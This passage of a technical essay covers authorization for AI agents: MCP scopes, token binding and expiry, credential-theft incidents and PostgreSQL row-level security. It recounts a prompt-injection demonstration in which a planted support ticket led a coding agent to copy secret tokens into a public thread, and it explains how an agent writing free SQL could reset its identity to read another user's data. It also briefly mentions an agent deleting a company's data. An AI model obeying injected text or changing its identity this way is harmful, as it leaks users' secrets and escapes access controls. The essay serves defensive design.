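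The starting set of scopes can also be wide. If the 401 reply lists no scopes, the client requests everything in the server's published list, `scopes_supported`. The guide's rationale is that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough about the service to choose, so the authorization server and the user should decide at the consent screen. Under the specification, the published list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, and the guide describes publishing every scope as a common mistake. If a developer makes that mistake, clients will have full access from the start, so no later refusal will reveal it.

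Servers may also request more scopes than an operation needs. When a server refuses an operation, the guide recommends that it list the required scope along with related scopes that are commonly used with it, so that the user has to give consent fewer times. A file server might reasonably treat deleting as related to writing, so an assistant that only needed to correct a date in a plan would also get permission to delete the plan.

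Some applications have not handled step-up. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes an error for a missing write scope with no way to grant it during the session. The user apparently had to log out and consent again from the beginning. *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that OpenAI's documentation for building apps differs from MCP's on how scopes should escalate. These are single reports, and the companies may have fixed the problems since. Still, a service that can't rely on clients to step up has a strong reason to request every scope at the start.

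### Tokens that work at one server only

Scopes limit what a client can do with a token, and MCP has separate rules about which servers the token works on. An assistant may connect to dozens of MCP servers run by different people, some of whom are dishonest.

Suppose Ana adds a weather server whose metadata falsely lists her employer's authorization server as its own. She consents on a familiar sign-in page, and the client sends the resulting token to the weather server. Its operator could then use the token to read the company folder. To prevent this, the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires clients to send a `resource` parameter containing the address of the server the token is for. The authorization server can then refuse the request, because it does not serve any weather service, or issue a token whose audience is the weather server. The file server will reject such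 a token. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* page states that this binding works only when the authorization server supports it, although clients must send the parameter either way.

The file server has to check the audience of every token it receives. Otherwise a thief could replay a token stolen from, say, an expenses app that uses the same authorization server and scope names.

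The third rule forbids *token passthrough*, in which an MCP server accepts a token from the client and forwards it unchanged to the service behind the server. This is the easiest design for a server that wraps Salesforce's API, but a thief with a stolen Salesforce token could use the server as a proxy to extract data, and Salesforce's logs could attribute the requests to the wrong source. The client could also use the same token to call Salesforce directly, bypassing any rate limit or filter in the MCP server. The MCP server must instead obtain a separate token from Salesforce's authorization server, for example through the exchange that Amazon's AgentCore performs. However, the rule doesn't require the second token to identify Ana, so an MCP server that calls Salesforce through an unrestricted service account still complies.

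Obtaining the second token allows another confused-deputy attack, which the guide describes. The MCP server is normally registered with the outside service as a single client, however many assistants connect to it. When Ana first approves it, the outside service may store a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server, with a return address the attacker controls, and sends Ana a link. When she clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The MCP server sends a code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token to act as Ana. The MCP server can prevent this by showing its own consent page for each new client, with the client's name, the scopes and the return address, before it contacts the outside service.

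This attack relies on letting any client register itself automatically. South criticises such registration because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no accountable developer. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates it in favour of a scheme in which a client's identifier is a web address from which the authorization server fetches a description of the client. A malicious program on Ana's own computer can still pose as a trusted client, because the scheme proves who controls the domain but not which program on her computer is waiting to receive the code.

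The July revision also addresses *mix-up attacks*, in which an attacker runs one of the many authorization servers a client uses and tricks the client into sending it an authorization code issued by an honest server. The client must now record which authorization server it expects before opening the browser, and compare it with the issuer named in the response. This check gives no protection if the honest server leaves its name out of the response, and the specification so far only recommends including it.

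### How narrow a scope can be

MCP defines how a client requests scopes, but each service defines its own. WunderGraph's server, for example, has separate scopes for connecting, listing tools and calling tools, and each tool can also require its own scope. The specification also lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so the server could require one scope for editing a draft and another for editing a published page.

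Most agents, though, work with services whose scopes somebody designed years ago for ordinary applications. Google's are typical. The long-standing definitions of some Gmail and Drive scopes are roughly as follows:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | read all messages and settings |
| `gmail.send` | send mail, without reading any |
| `gmail.compose` | manage drafts and send mail |
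| `drive.readonly` | see and download all files |
| `drive.file` | see, edit, create and delete only the files the user opens or creates with the application |

An assistant that needs one invoice from Ana's mailbox has to request `gmail.readonly`, which also covers years of private correspondence and any password-reset links that arrive while it works. Google has scopes limited to the open message, but only for add-ons that run inside Gmail. Ana also can't let an assistant write drafts for her to check without letting it send them, because `gmail.compose` covers both. The token still allows sending even if the assistant isn't given a tool for it.

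`drive.file` permits more actions than `drive.readonly`, including editing and deleting, but it covers only files that the user has chosen to use with the application. It may well be the safer of the two for an agent exposed to injected text, since an agent instructed to collect every contract in Ana's Drive would find only the files she had picked. The drawback is that the agent can't search for a file whose name she has forgotten, which is one of the things people want agents for.

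A developer can put an MCP server in front of Gmail and define a narrower scope, such as `mail:invoices:read`. The MCP server enforces that scope in its own code, while its Gmail token still covers the whole mailbox. The narrower scope protects against a misled agent or a stolen MCP token, but not against a bug in the server. Even well-designed scopes describe kinds of access rather than tasks.

### Servers outside the scheme

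Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the protocol while accepting requests from anyone. The specification recommends that servers reached over the web follow its authorization rules if they support authorization.

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the assistant launches them as separate programs and exchanges text with them directly. The specification advises these servers to take credentials from their environment instead of using its OAuth procedure, so users often paste an API key into a configuration file. The Model Context Protocol tutorial explains that a local program has other ways to obtain credentials, including third-party libraries built into the server, and some of these may open a browser for consent. With a plain key, however, the server doesn't send a 401 reply listing a minimal scope, and the user sees no consent screen before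 the first write. The agent can do everything the key allows from the start, and the user may have created that key for some other purpose.

OAuth scopes don't limit a local server's access to the user's machine. Local servers run with the same privileges as the assistant, so a malicious one may be able to read the user's files without calling any API. The guide recommends running local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network.

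Few servers seem to use OAuth. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, cites a survey by the security company Astrix that found it in only 8.5% of MCP servers. Hyrax considers most of the rest noncompliant because, in its reading, the November 2025 revision made OAuth mandatory for web-based servers. The specification doesn't support that reading, and if the survey included local servers, it counted many that have no reason to use OAuth. Even so, the low figure means that the session in the table is far from universal in MCP, whose developer kits have passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

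### Consent fatigue

If clients dropped `files:write` after every save and asked Ana again for the next, an assistant with 200 dates to correct would show her 200 consent screens, instead of the one she sees under the union rule. South's argument against asking for approval at each step, which rests on examples like the advertising agent with its hundreds of calls, therefore also supports letting scopes accumulate. South points out that this is hard to reconcile with the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, because nobody can meaningfully review thousands of small decisions a day.

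The screens can also leave out details the user needs to judge a request, and showing fewer screens would not fix this. Ana's second screen shows that the assistant wants to write files. It need not show which file, what change, or whether the request came from her instruction or from a sentence in somebody's document, so she could read it carefully and still approve the wrong thing.

South proposes replacing most prompts with preset limits that software can enforce. An administrator might let the advertising agent move up to €500 a day between existing campaigns. South would have the service that holds the budget enforce the limit, so it applies even if the model misreads its task. Someone has to choose the amount, and the service has to track how much the agent has moved each day. An attacker who stays within the limit can still move money, but the company knows the most it can lose in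 a day.

Another proposal is for users to approve a goal in ordinary language, such as booking travel for a conference, which the system turns into specific permissions. South would use AI for the translation and conventional software for the enforcement, so that the agent stays within those permissions even if it later misunderstands the request. This seems right, but it moves the risk to the translation. If the AI interprets "book my travel" as including access to all of Ana's mail, the software will allow that access, even though Ana approved only the request to book travel.

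Companies can also take the decision away from users. The Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp*, an index of the project's blog, lists a stable extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It lets an organisation grant access to MCP servers through its identity provider, so employees find the servers connected when they first log in and, as with Cross App Access, don't have to go through separate consent screens. The extension doesn't make the grants narrower, and an administrator who chooses scopes for a whole department knows even less than Ana about what a particular task will need.

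In South's remaining proposal, a policy service assesses each action, allows routine ones and sends unusual ones to the user's phone for approval, using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent can do other work while it waits. The request can include a message describing the proposed action, so Ana might see "change the campaign budget from €20,000 to €90,000" where a scope screen would show only a request to write files. She would probably refuse that change. But the policy service might treat a smaller change, or saving a copy of the plan to a folder the supplier can open, as routine and allow it without asking her.

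## Token lifetime and the Salesloft Drift theft

A thief who copies a bearer token can use an agent's permissions without deceiving the agent. In August 2025 an intruder did this with tokens belonging to Drift, an AI agent that chats with visitors to companies' websites. The tokens gave access to the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers.

Salesloft, which owns Drift, kept these tokens in its own cloud. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded material from several code repositories. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connections to other services. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft stored deployment secrets in GitHub, so anyone with access to the GitHub account could get into AWS. In September, CyberScoop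 reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered either system, or why the tokens were in that cloud environment.

In Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the intruder used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August. The intruder exported large volumes of data, including customer accounts, user records, sales opportunities and support cases, and then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift.

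Salesloft at first said that the theft had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google reported that on 9 August the intruder had also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to mailboxes that someone had individually connected to Drift. The Salesforce connection gave much wider access, and the intruder used it to steal the text of support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had used Drift to let website visitors contact it.

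### The same theft with three kinds of credential

Cloudflare (2025) published a log of the intruder's activity, timed to the second. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the types of record. The intruder explored further on 13 and 14 August, returned after nearly 48 hours to count the support cases, and exported them on 17 August in 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

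The table shows how these times apply to three hypothetical credentials if the thief copied each one just before the first login, when the access token was new, and had no further access to Drift's storage.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Static key | One-hour access token alone | Access token with its refresh token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Thief lists record types | works | works | works |
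| 12 August, 23:14 | Access token expires | works | stops working | thief gets a new access token |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Thief queries support cases | works | refused | works |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Thief exports support cases | works | refused | works |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's OAuth tokens | still works | already expired | stops working |
| After 20 August | Customer learns of the theft | works until someone replaces it | expired | revoked |

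A one-hour token looks more effective in this case than it should, because the thief spent days exploring before exporting the cases. Someone who knew that the token would soon expire could have exported them at once, with more than 50 minutes to spare. Still, Cloudflare believes that the intruder used those days to learn which limits to stay within to avoid detection, and an hour would have left much less time for that.

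The effect of the refresh token is easy to calculate. Let *t* be the time of the theft, *L* the lifetime of an access token, and *R* the time when someone revokes the refresh token. A thief with only the access token can use it for at most *L*. A thief who also has the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until *R*, and if the service doesn't check for revocation, the last one may work for another *L*. The longest possible exposure is therefore

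*R* − *t* + *L*.

If nobody notices the theft for a week, cutting the access token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes shortens the exposure by only 55 minutes, out of just over a week.

A client that runs on a company's servers normally has its own secret, which the authorization server requires along with the refresh token to issue a new access token. An intruder inside the company's cloud may find both. Salesloft later replaced the client keys for the OAuth connections it managed, which invalidated all the affected tokens. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key, so they had to revoke the key at that service themselves.

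### Rotation and revocation

With *refresh token rotation*, each time the client uses a refresh token, the authorization server cancels it and issues a new one. If an agent and a thief both hold refresh token R1 and the thief uses it first, the thief receives R2. When the agent next tries to renew with the cancelled R1, the server cannot distinguish the agent from the thief, so it cancels R2 as well, and the user has to reconnect the agent. The draft of OAuth 2.1 requires either rotation or a key-bound refresh token for programs that cannot keep a client secret, such as desktop applications.

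Rotation exposes a theft only after both the thief and the agent have tried to use the same refresh token. If a thief copies the refresh token of an agent that nobody uses any more, the thief can keep renewing it indefinitely without causing a conflict. An attacker who controls the agent's process can also avoid a conflict by letting the agent renew as usual and reading each new access token from its memory.

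Rotation also causes false alarms. If an agent runs several workers that share a refresh token, two of them may try to renew it at the same moment, and the server will treat the second request as token theft and disconnect all the workers. Some servers avoid this by accepting the old token for a few extra seconds, but a thief can also use it during that time.

Revocation depends on somebody noticing the theft. Salesloft revoked access three days after the attacker exported Cloudflare's data, which prevented further access but not the loss. Revocation also didn't disable other secrets in the stolen data. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It saw no suspicious use of these tokens but replaced them all.

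Even a company that notices an exposed key may fail to revoke it. In May 2026, LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI models, accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to its internal system for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company spotted and removed the file but left the key active. In October an attacker used the key to enter the system and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers it was installed on. People downloaded this version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours before it was removed. If the key had expired after a month, the attacker could not have used it in October.

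### Tokens bound to a key

A service can reject a copied token if the token works only with a private key. DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession") is one way to do this. The client generates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. With each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the HTTP method, the URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service verifies the signature and checks that the public key matches the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token but not the private key cannot produce a valid signature.

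Mutual TLS gets the same result when the encrypted connection opens. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but with mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token works only over a connection made with that client certificate. Both methods can protect refresh tokens as well as access tokens.

In the Drift theft, the protection would have depended on where Salesloft kept the private keys. If Salesloft had stored them next to the tokens, the intruder could have taken both. A hardware module that signs requests but never releases its keys would have made the copied tokens useless on the rented server from which the intruder exported Cloudflare's data. The intruder would have had to work from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing.

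Restricting the IP addresses from which Drift's credentials could be used would have been a simpler way to get part of this protection. Drift connected to its customers' services from a known set of addresses, which Salesloft published after the theft so that customers could look for connections from anywhere else. A rule that accepted Drift's credentials only from those addresses would have blocked the intruder's own servers. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions for all connections to outside vendors.

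An attacker who controls the agent's process can get around all of these measures, because the process must be able to sign its requests and already connects from an approved address. A hardware module can prevent the attacker from copying the key, but it will sign whatever the process submits. With DPoP, the attacker could also prepare signed statements for later use, unless the server requires each one to include a recent value from the server. Prompt injection doesn't require control of the process, because the host signs a harmful call from the model like any other.

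The same limit applies to short-lived credentials that the cloud platform issues to a running program. They show which program is calling, but not what it will do next. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes SPIFFE, a standard under which an identity service checks properties of the requesting process before issuing it a short-lived certificate or token. An agent can use this to prove its identity without a static key in a configuration file. That would be an improvement for many companies, since a survey the paper cites found that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys.

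### Intermediaries that hold the secret

Another approach is to keep the credential out of the agent's process. The agent sends its request to an intermediary, which checks it, adds the credential and passes it on to the service. The agent receives only the result. A prompt injection can't make the agent reveal an API key it doesn't have, and an attacker who takes over the agent finds no credential that works elsewhere. Amazon's AgentCore does this in part, since the agent's code never handles a refresh token.

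Zhou and Zhang describe two research designs that differ in what the agent can request. In MiniScope, the intermediary handles requests within the permissions of a session and never shows the agent a reusable credential, but a misled agent can still request anything the session allows. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of a single operation, and a custodian holding the credentials carries out only the operation that matches this description. If Ana approves moving €500 to a campaign, an attacker who controls the agent cannot change the amount to €50,000 without another approval. But she has to approve each protected operation, which brings back consent fatigue.

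These designs move the secret to an intermediary, which gives attackers more reason to break into it. Salesloft was such an intermediary, since it held tokens for hundreds of customers. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a LiteLLM gateway, a server that forwards an organisation's requests to several AI providers and holds the credentials for them. The attackers ran code inside the gateway's process and read the credentials from its environment. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026) reports a similar loss at Airbyte, which moves data between its customers' systems. An attacker obtained some of the credentials customers had stored with Airbyte, and the company afterwards replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived, narrow ones.

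An intermediary can protect stored secrets better if it cannot decrypt them. In November 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of an employee at the password manager 1Password and used it to put malicious code on the company's backend systems. The code copied customers' names and email addresses but could not open their vaults, because the company does not have the passwords and secret keys that protect them (1Password, 2026). This protection works when the user is present to unlock the vault. An intermediary that makes requests for an agent while the user is away must be able to use the credential on its own, so an attacker who takes over the intermediary can use it too.

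### Railway's stored secrets

Developers run applications on Railway, a cloud hosting company, and store the API keys these applications need as environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. Railway had encrypted its customers' secrets but also needed to decrypt them, and in October 2026 an attacker decrypted some of them.

*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway's own account, traces the attack to a flaw in the servers that build customers' applications. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the attacker used the flaw to read a credential that these servers used for internal systems. Railway had meant the credential only for build work, but its internal task scheduler also accepted it. Through the scheduler, the attacker read records of other builds, including some customers' variables, and was able to get a copy of Railway's source code. An alert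 reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway replaced the credential at 17:28, ten hours after the theft.

By then the attacker could look for other ways in. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent* describes how the attacker found a misconfigured authentication mechanism in the source code and used it to get temporary cloud credentials. Their short lifetime gave little protection, because the system had issued them to the attacker, who quickly used them to find longer-lived ones. According to Antipov's Russian news report *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* (2026), these included a login key for a management server, where the attacker found the data needed to decrypt customers' variables. The attacker sent requests to the decryption service from 04:42 to 07:14 on 21 October, mostly for AI providers' keys. Railway had removed the attacker from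 its systems by 09:24.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, were affected. This is an upper limit because Railway can tell from its logs where decryption may have succeeded, but not exactly which values the attacker took. People used the stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in charges for AI models. Railway is seeking refunds from the providers and has promised to cover whatever they don't refund.

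Removing the attacker did not disable the stolen keys. Railway's first notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), advised all users to replace every secret they had stored on Railway and said that the company had asked AI providers to revoke keys. Railway had also paused deployments, so customers could not yet release new versions of their applications. Some may have had to choose between leaving a stolen key active and breaking an application that depended on it.

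The build records also contained safer credentials, the GitHub tokens that builds used to fetch customers' code. Each token gave read-only access to one repository, so a thief could not have used it to change the code or open the customer's other repositories. Railway found no sign that the attacker had downloaded any customer's code.

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, followed two stolen keys after one of that October's many breaches, which they do not identify. The thieves tested both keys within 30 minutes. For several days they made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each, apparently to check that the keys still worked. Starting four days after the first test, they used one key to make about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours, before someone disabled it. A one-hour credential might have passed the first test but would have expired long before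 the heavy use began.

Two keys are a small sample, and Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, which sells cloud security. Thieves who expected credentials to expire would presumably move faster. At the average rate over those thirty hours, a thief could make about 27,000 calls in an hour. Even so, the delay suggests that the thieves counted on static keys continuing to work, and a market in stolen keys would be much harder to run if the keys expired before anyone could sell them.

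### Misuse before the token expires

Expiry limits how long a stolen token works, but does little to stop an agent from misusing its own token. The export from Cloudflare would have finished within the lifetime of a five-minute token, and an agent deleted data belonging to the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Expiry doesn't help in longer sessions either, because the host renews the token automatically and cannot detect that the model is now following an instruction from a stranger's email.

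For long tasks, shorter lifetimes also mean more renewals. Suppose an agent works for eight hours and calls five services, each of which needs its own token. Not counting the five tokens it starts with, the agent needs 35 renewals with one-hour tokens and 475 with five-minute tokens. If one renewal in 10,000 fails and the agent doesn't retry, about 0.35% of such jobs will stop early with one-hour tokens and about 4.6% with five-minute tokens. Developers can reduce this by renewing tokens well before they expire, so the agent has time to retry. Long outages are harder to handle because an agent with five-minute tokens can't work for more than five minutes after the authorization server goes down.

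When a renewal needs a new login, the task stops, perhaps with half of the records changed, until the user comes back. To avoid this, a developer will be tempted to use a longer-lived refresh token or a service account, but either one would give a thief more access if stolen.

In return, if the authorization server checks the user's current permissions at each renewal, frequent renewals cut off the agent sooner after the user loses access. But the server doesn't check the agent's unfinished work when it renews a token. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message still waiting to be sent when the user withdraws approval for it. Ana might approve an email to a supplier on Monday and change her mind on Wednesday. If nobody removes the email from the agent's queue, the agent can send it on Thursday with a token issued a minute earlier.

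## Database roles and the Supabase support-ticket demonstration

The last check on an agent's database request is the role its query runs under, which determines what the query is allowed to read or change. In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed that a stranger could extract secrets from a database by filing a support ticket if the agent that read the ticket had too powerful a role.

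The demonstration used Supabase, a company that hosts databases for application developers, and its MCP server, which lets an agent run SQL queries. *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, by Tansive, a developer of policy software for agents, describes the mock support system, which had one table for tickets, one for the messages in each ticket's thread, and a private one, `integration_tokens`, for API keys.

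In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison quotes General Analysis's account of the attack. A developer asked the Cursor coding agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contained instructions telling the agent to read `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent did both. The attacker could then read the tokens in the thread, as any customer would, and delete the message.

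The attack relied on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. This combination usually arises when a user connects several MCP servers, but here a single server provided all three. The data left through an ordinary write to the messages table, which the server's read-only mode would have blocked.

No attacker is known to have done this to a real company. In September, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) stated that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that row-level security, the database's rules on who may see which rows, remained "fully enforced". General Analysis had written that the agent's role bypassed those rules. Both statements are accurate. The database exempts certain roles from row-level security by design, and the agent was using one of them. Supabase acknowledged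 that the server had run with higher privileges. The lack of reports is only modestly reassuring, because such a theft would appear in the logs as a developer's own agent reading one table and writing to another.

### Roles, grants and row-level security

Supabase's databases run on PostgreSQL, where a role can represent a person, a program or a group. An administrator gives a role access to a table with *grants*. Reading, inserting, updating and deleting each need their own grant. A grant can cover only some of a table's columns, so a support worker could see which services a customer has connected without seeing the tokens.

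Grants cannot limit a role to certain rows of a table, but row-level security can, as PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains. Once someone turns it on for a table, ordinary roles see no rows until a *policy* lets them. A policy is a true-or-false expression that the database evaluates for each row, normally before it applies any condition in the query. The policy's `USING` clause determines which existing rows a role can see or change, and its `WITH CHECK` clause determines what new or changed rows may contain. If several policies apply, a row normally has to satisfy only one of them, so adding a policy usually widens access. However, every row must also satisfy any policy that an administrator has marked as restrictive.

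Superusers, roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute and, normally, the table's owner bypass row-level security. The agent in the demonstration used Supabase's `service_role`, which bypasses every policy. Commands that act on a whole table, such as `TRUNCATE`, which empties it, also ignore policies, so the only way to prevent a role from running them is not to grant it the privilege.

Suppose Mia and Tom answer support messages, and both belong to a group role called `support_staff`. The database has these two tables:

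| `support_messages`: id | assigned_to | body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mia | The invoice has the wrong address |
| 2 | mia | (instructions to copy the tokens) |
| 3 | tom | I can't log in |

| `integration_tokens`: owner | service | token |
|---|---|---|
| mia | calendar | tok-1 |
| tom | chat | tok-2 |
| billing | payments | tok-3 |

An administrator sets up the following grants and policies:

```sql
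GRANT SELECT ON support_messages TO ticket_reader, support_staff;
GRANT SELECT ON integration_tokens TO support_staff;

ALTER TABLE support_messages ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE integration_tokens ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY all_messages ON support_messages
  FOR SELECT TO ticket_reader USING (true);
CREATE POLICY own_messages ON support_messages
  FOR SELECT TO support_staff USING (assigned_to = current_user);
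CREATE POLICY own_tokens ON integration_tokens
  FOR SELECT TO support_staff USING (owner = current_user);
```

The `service_role` has grants on both tables as well as its exemption. If an agent runs the same two queries under each role, it gets these rows:

| Role | `SELECT id, assigned_to FROM support_messages` | `SELECT owner, token FROM integration_tokens` |
|---|---|---|
| `service_role` | (1, mia), (2, mia), (3, tom) | (mia, tok-1), (tom, tok-2), (billing, tok-3) |
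| `ticket_reader` | (1, mia), (2, mia), (3, tom) | error: permission denied |
| `mia` | (1, mia), (2, mia) | (mia, tok-1) |

All three roles can read message 2, so the agent may receive the injected instructions under any of them. As `service_role`, it can then collect every token. As `mia`, it can get only her own token, which she is entitled to see, and as `ticket_reader` it can get none.

To reply, Mia would also need a grant to insert messages. A `WITH CHECK` policy could require each reply to belong to one of her tickets, but it couldn't easily distinguish a helpful reply from one containing a copied token.

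The requesting user in the demonstration was a developer, who in a small company may be entitled to read every table. In that case, passing the developer's identity through to the database would have left all the tokens exposed. In the earlier formula, *U* would already include everything, so the protection would have to come from a narrow *S* or *P*, such as the `ticket_reader` role.

Tansive instead put a filter in front of the MCP server. The filter parses each query and rejects those that touch forbidden tables, though the post says PostgreSQL roles could have handled this case. Roles seem safer where they are available, because a filter has to interpret every query exactly as the database will, and a forbidden query that it misparses can get through.

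#### Missing rows and indirect leaks

A missing grant produces an error, but a policy removes rows silently. If Mia's agent counts the support messages, it gets two, with no sign that a third exists, and may wrongly tell her that the company has only two. PostgreSQL's `row_security = off` setting makes such a query fail instead of returning a partial answer. Despite its name, it does not give anyone access to hidden rows. The setting is meant mainly for backups, where missing rows could be disastrous, but it would also suit agent reports that must be complete.

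An agent can also learn about hidden rows indirectly. Checks that a value is unique, or that it refers to an existing row in another table, ignore row-level security. If every customer's email address must be unique, an agent that tries to insert an address and gets a duplicate error learns that the customer exists. Google Cloud also warns that policies on tables may not apply to views of those tables (stored queries that behave like tables) without extra configuration.

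A policy can look up the user's permissions in another table each time a query runs, so a permission change can take effect long before an access token expires. PostgreSQL's documentation describes a small remaining gap. In its example, an administrator lowers Mallory's clearance and, in the same transaction, puts new secret text in a row she could already see. If Mallory has already started a query that is waiting to lock that row, the database may check her old clearance and return the new text. The administrator can avoid this by locking the permissions table during the change, or by waiting for running transactions to finish before adding the secret.

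### Carrying the user's identity through a connection pool

In the example, Mia has her own database role, but most web applications don't give their users one. EDB's *Application users vs. Row Level Security* (2016) explains that applications typically log in to the database with one shared account and keep a list of users in an ordinary table. They need that table anyway to store details such as a user's department.

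Open database connections are another reason, because each one takes up resources. PlanetScale, a database host, likens users with direct connections to guests in a house that gets crowded at around a hundred. Applications therefore often use a *connection pool*, a small set of open connections that many clients share. PgBouncer is a widely used pooling program, and its *Features* describes two ways to share them. With session pooling, a client keeps a connection until it disconnects. With transaction pooling, a client keeps a connection for only one transaction, a group of statements that take effect together or not at all, and the next transaction on that connection may belong to another client.

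On a shared account, `current_user` is the same for everybody, so a policy cannot use it to distinguish Mia from Tom. The application can instead put the user's name in a setting at the start of each transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.user_name = 'mia';
SELECT id, body FROM support_messages;
COMMIT;
```

The policy then compares `assigned_to` with `current_setting('app.user_name')`. `LOCAL` makes the setting lapse when the transaction ends. With a plain `SET`, Mia's name would stay on the connection after her request finished. If Tom's request used the same connection next and a bug stopped the application from setting his name, he would see Mia's messages. With `SET LOCAL`, the same bug would give him an error or an empty list.

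PgBouncer had a problem of this kind with two of PostgreSQL's built-in settings. According to PgBouncer (2026), under transaction pooling a client that changed `search_path`, which determines where the database looks for a table, could also change it for later clients on the same connection. The same happened when a client made its transactions read-only by default. Version 1.26.0, released in September 2026, tracks these settings separately for each client if the PostgreSQL version is recent enough. But PgBouncer can only track settings that PostgreSQL reports to it, and a developer's own setting such as `app.user_name` is not one of them, so the application still has to set the name in every transaction.

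Some programs do this automatically. PostgREST, which turns a PostgreSQL database into a web API, checks the signed token sent with each request and uses `SET LOCAL ROLE` to switch to the database role the token specifies. It runs the query in a transaction and makes the token's other claims available to policies as settings that last only for that transaction. PostGraphile, a similar program, also sets the role and claims with `LOCAL`. Either program can pass a user's identity from a token like those Okta or Microsoft issues to the policy that selects the rows.

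### When the agent writes the SQL

PostgREST builds SQL queries itself, so its clients do not send their own. Supabase's MCP server has a tool called `execute_sql` that runs whatever SQL the model writes. If a developer combined a tool like this with a shared account and `app.user_name`, the model's SQL would run in the same session as the setting that identifies the user. A misled agent could change the name to Tom's and then query the messages, and the database would correctly apply the policy and return Tom's messages. EDB warned in 2016, with human users in mind, that the approach "collapses once you allow the users to run arbitrary SQL".

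Setting the name with `LOCAL` does not help, because the agent's query runs inside the same transaction and can set it again. Switching roles has a similar weakness. According to Crunchy Data's copy of the PostgreSQL manual, any user can execute `RESET ROLE`, which normally restores the role that logged in. A shared login must belong to every role it switches to, so the agent could then switch to another user's role. A filter that rejects `SET` would not be enough, since an ordinary `SELECT` can call `set_config`, which does the same job. Both designs let the agent choose which user it acts as, the same mistake as letting the finance assistant choose the employee number in its tool call.

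#### Separate logins

If the agent logs in to the database as `mia`, its identity no longer depends on a setting it can change. The policies use `current_user`, `RESET ROLE` returns the agent to `mia`, and it can switch only to roles that Mia belongs to. Within those limits, it can write any SQL.

Separate database logins make connection pooling harder, because a pool cannot simply reuse a connection opened as Mia for a request from Tom. According to PgBouncer, the number of pools would grow without limit if many users connected infrequently, and version 1.26.0 adds an optional setting to remove unused pools. Separate logins are therefore easier to manage for a company's staff than for the customers of a large website.

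Supabase's *Feature Preview* (2026) describes an experimental feature for developers. An administrator chooses which database roles each project member may use and for how long, from minutes up to 90 days. Members log in with a personal token instead of the database password, so the company can see who connected and under which role. Removing someone from the project immediately ends their ability to log in. A developer could use this to give an agent the `ticket_reader` role for an afternoon, but customers can't have such access because it is limited to project members.

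#### Fixed queries

A developer can also write the SQL in advance and let the model supply only some of the values:

```sql
SELECT id, body FROM support_messages
WHERE assigned_to = $1 AND id > $2;
```

The host takes `$1` from the signed-in user's token, and the model chooses `$2`. The database receives these values separately from the query text, so it treats them as data even if they contain SQL. The model cannot change a setting, and it cannot reach `integration_tokens` because no query offered to it uses that table. The queries should still run under a narrow role in case the developer makes a mistake in one of them.

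The agent can then answer only questions that the developer foresaw. EDB makes the same complaint about an older practice of hiding tables behind approved functions, which left users stuck when no function did what they needed. This limit hardly matters for an assistant that lists a customer's orders, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that people use to explore data.

#### Free SQL with a protected identity

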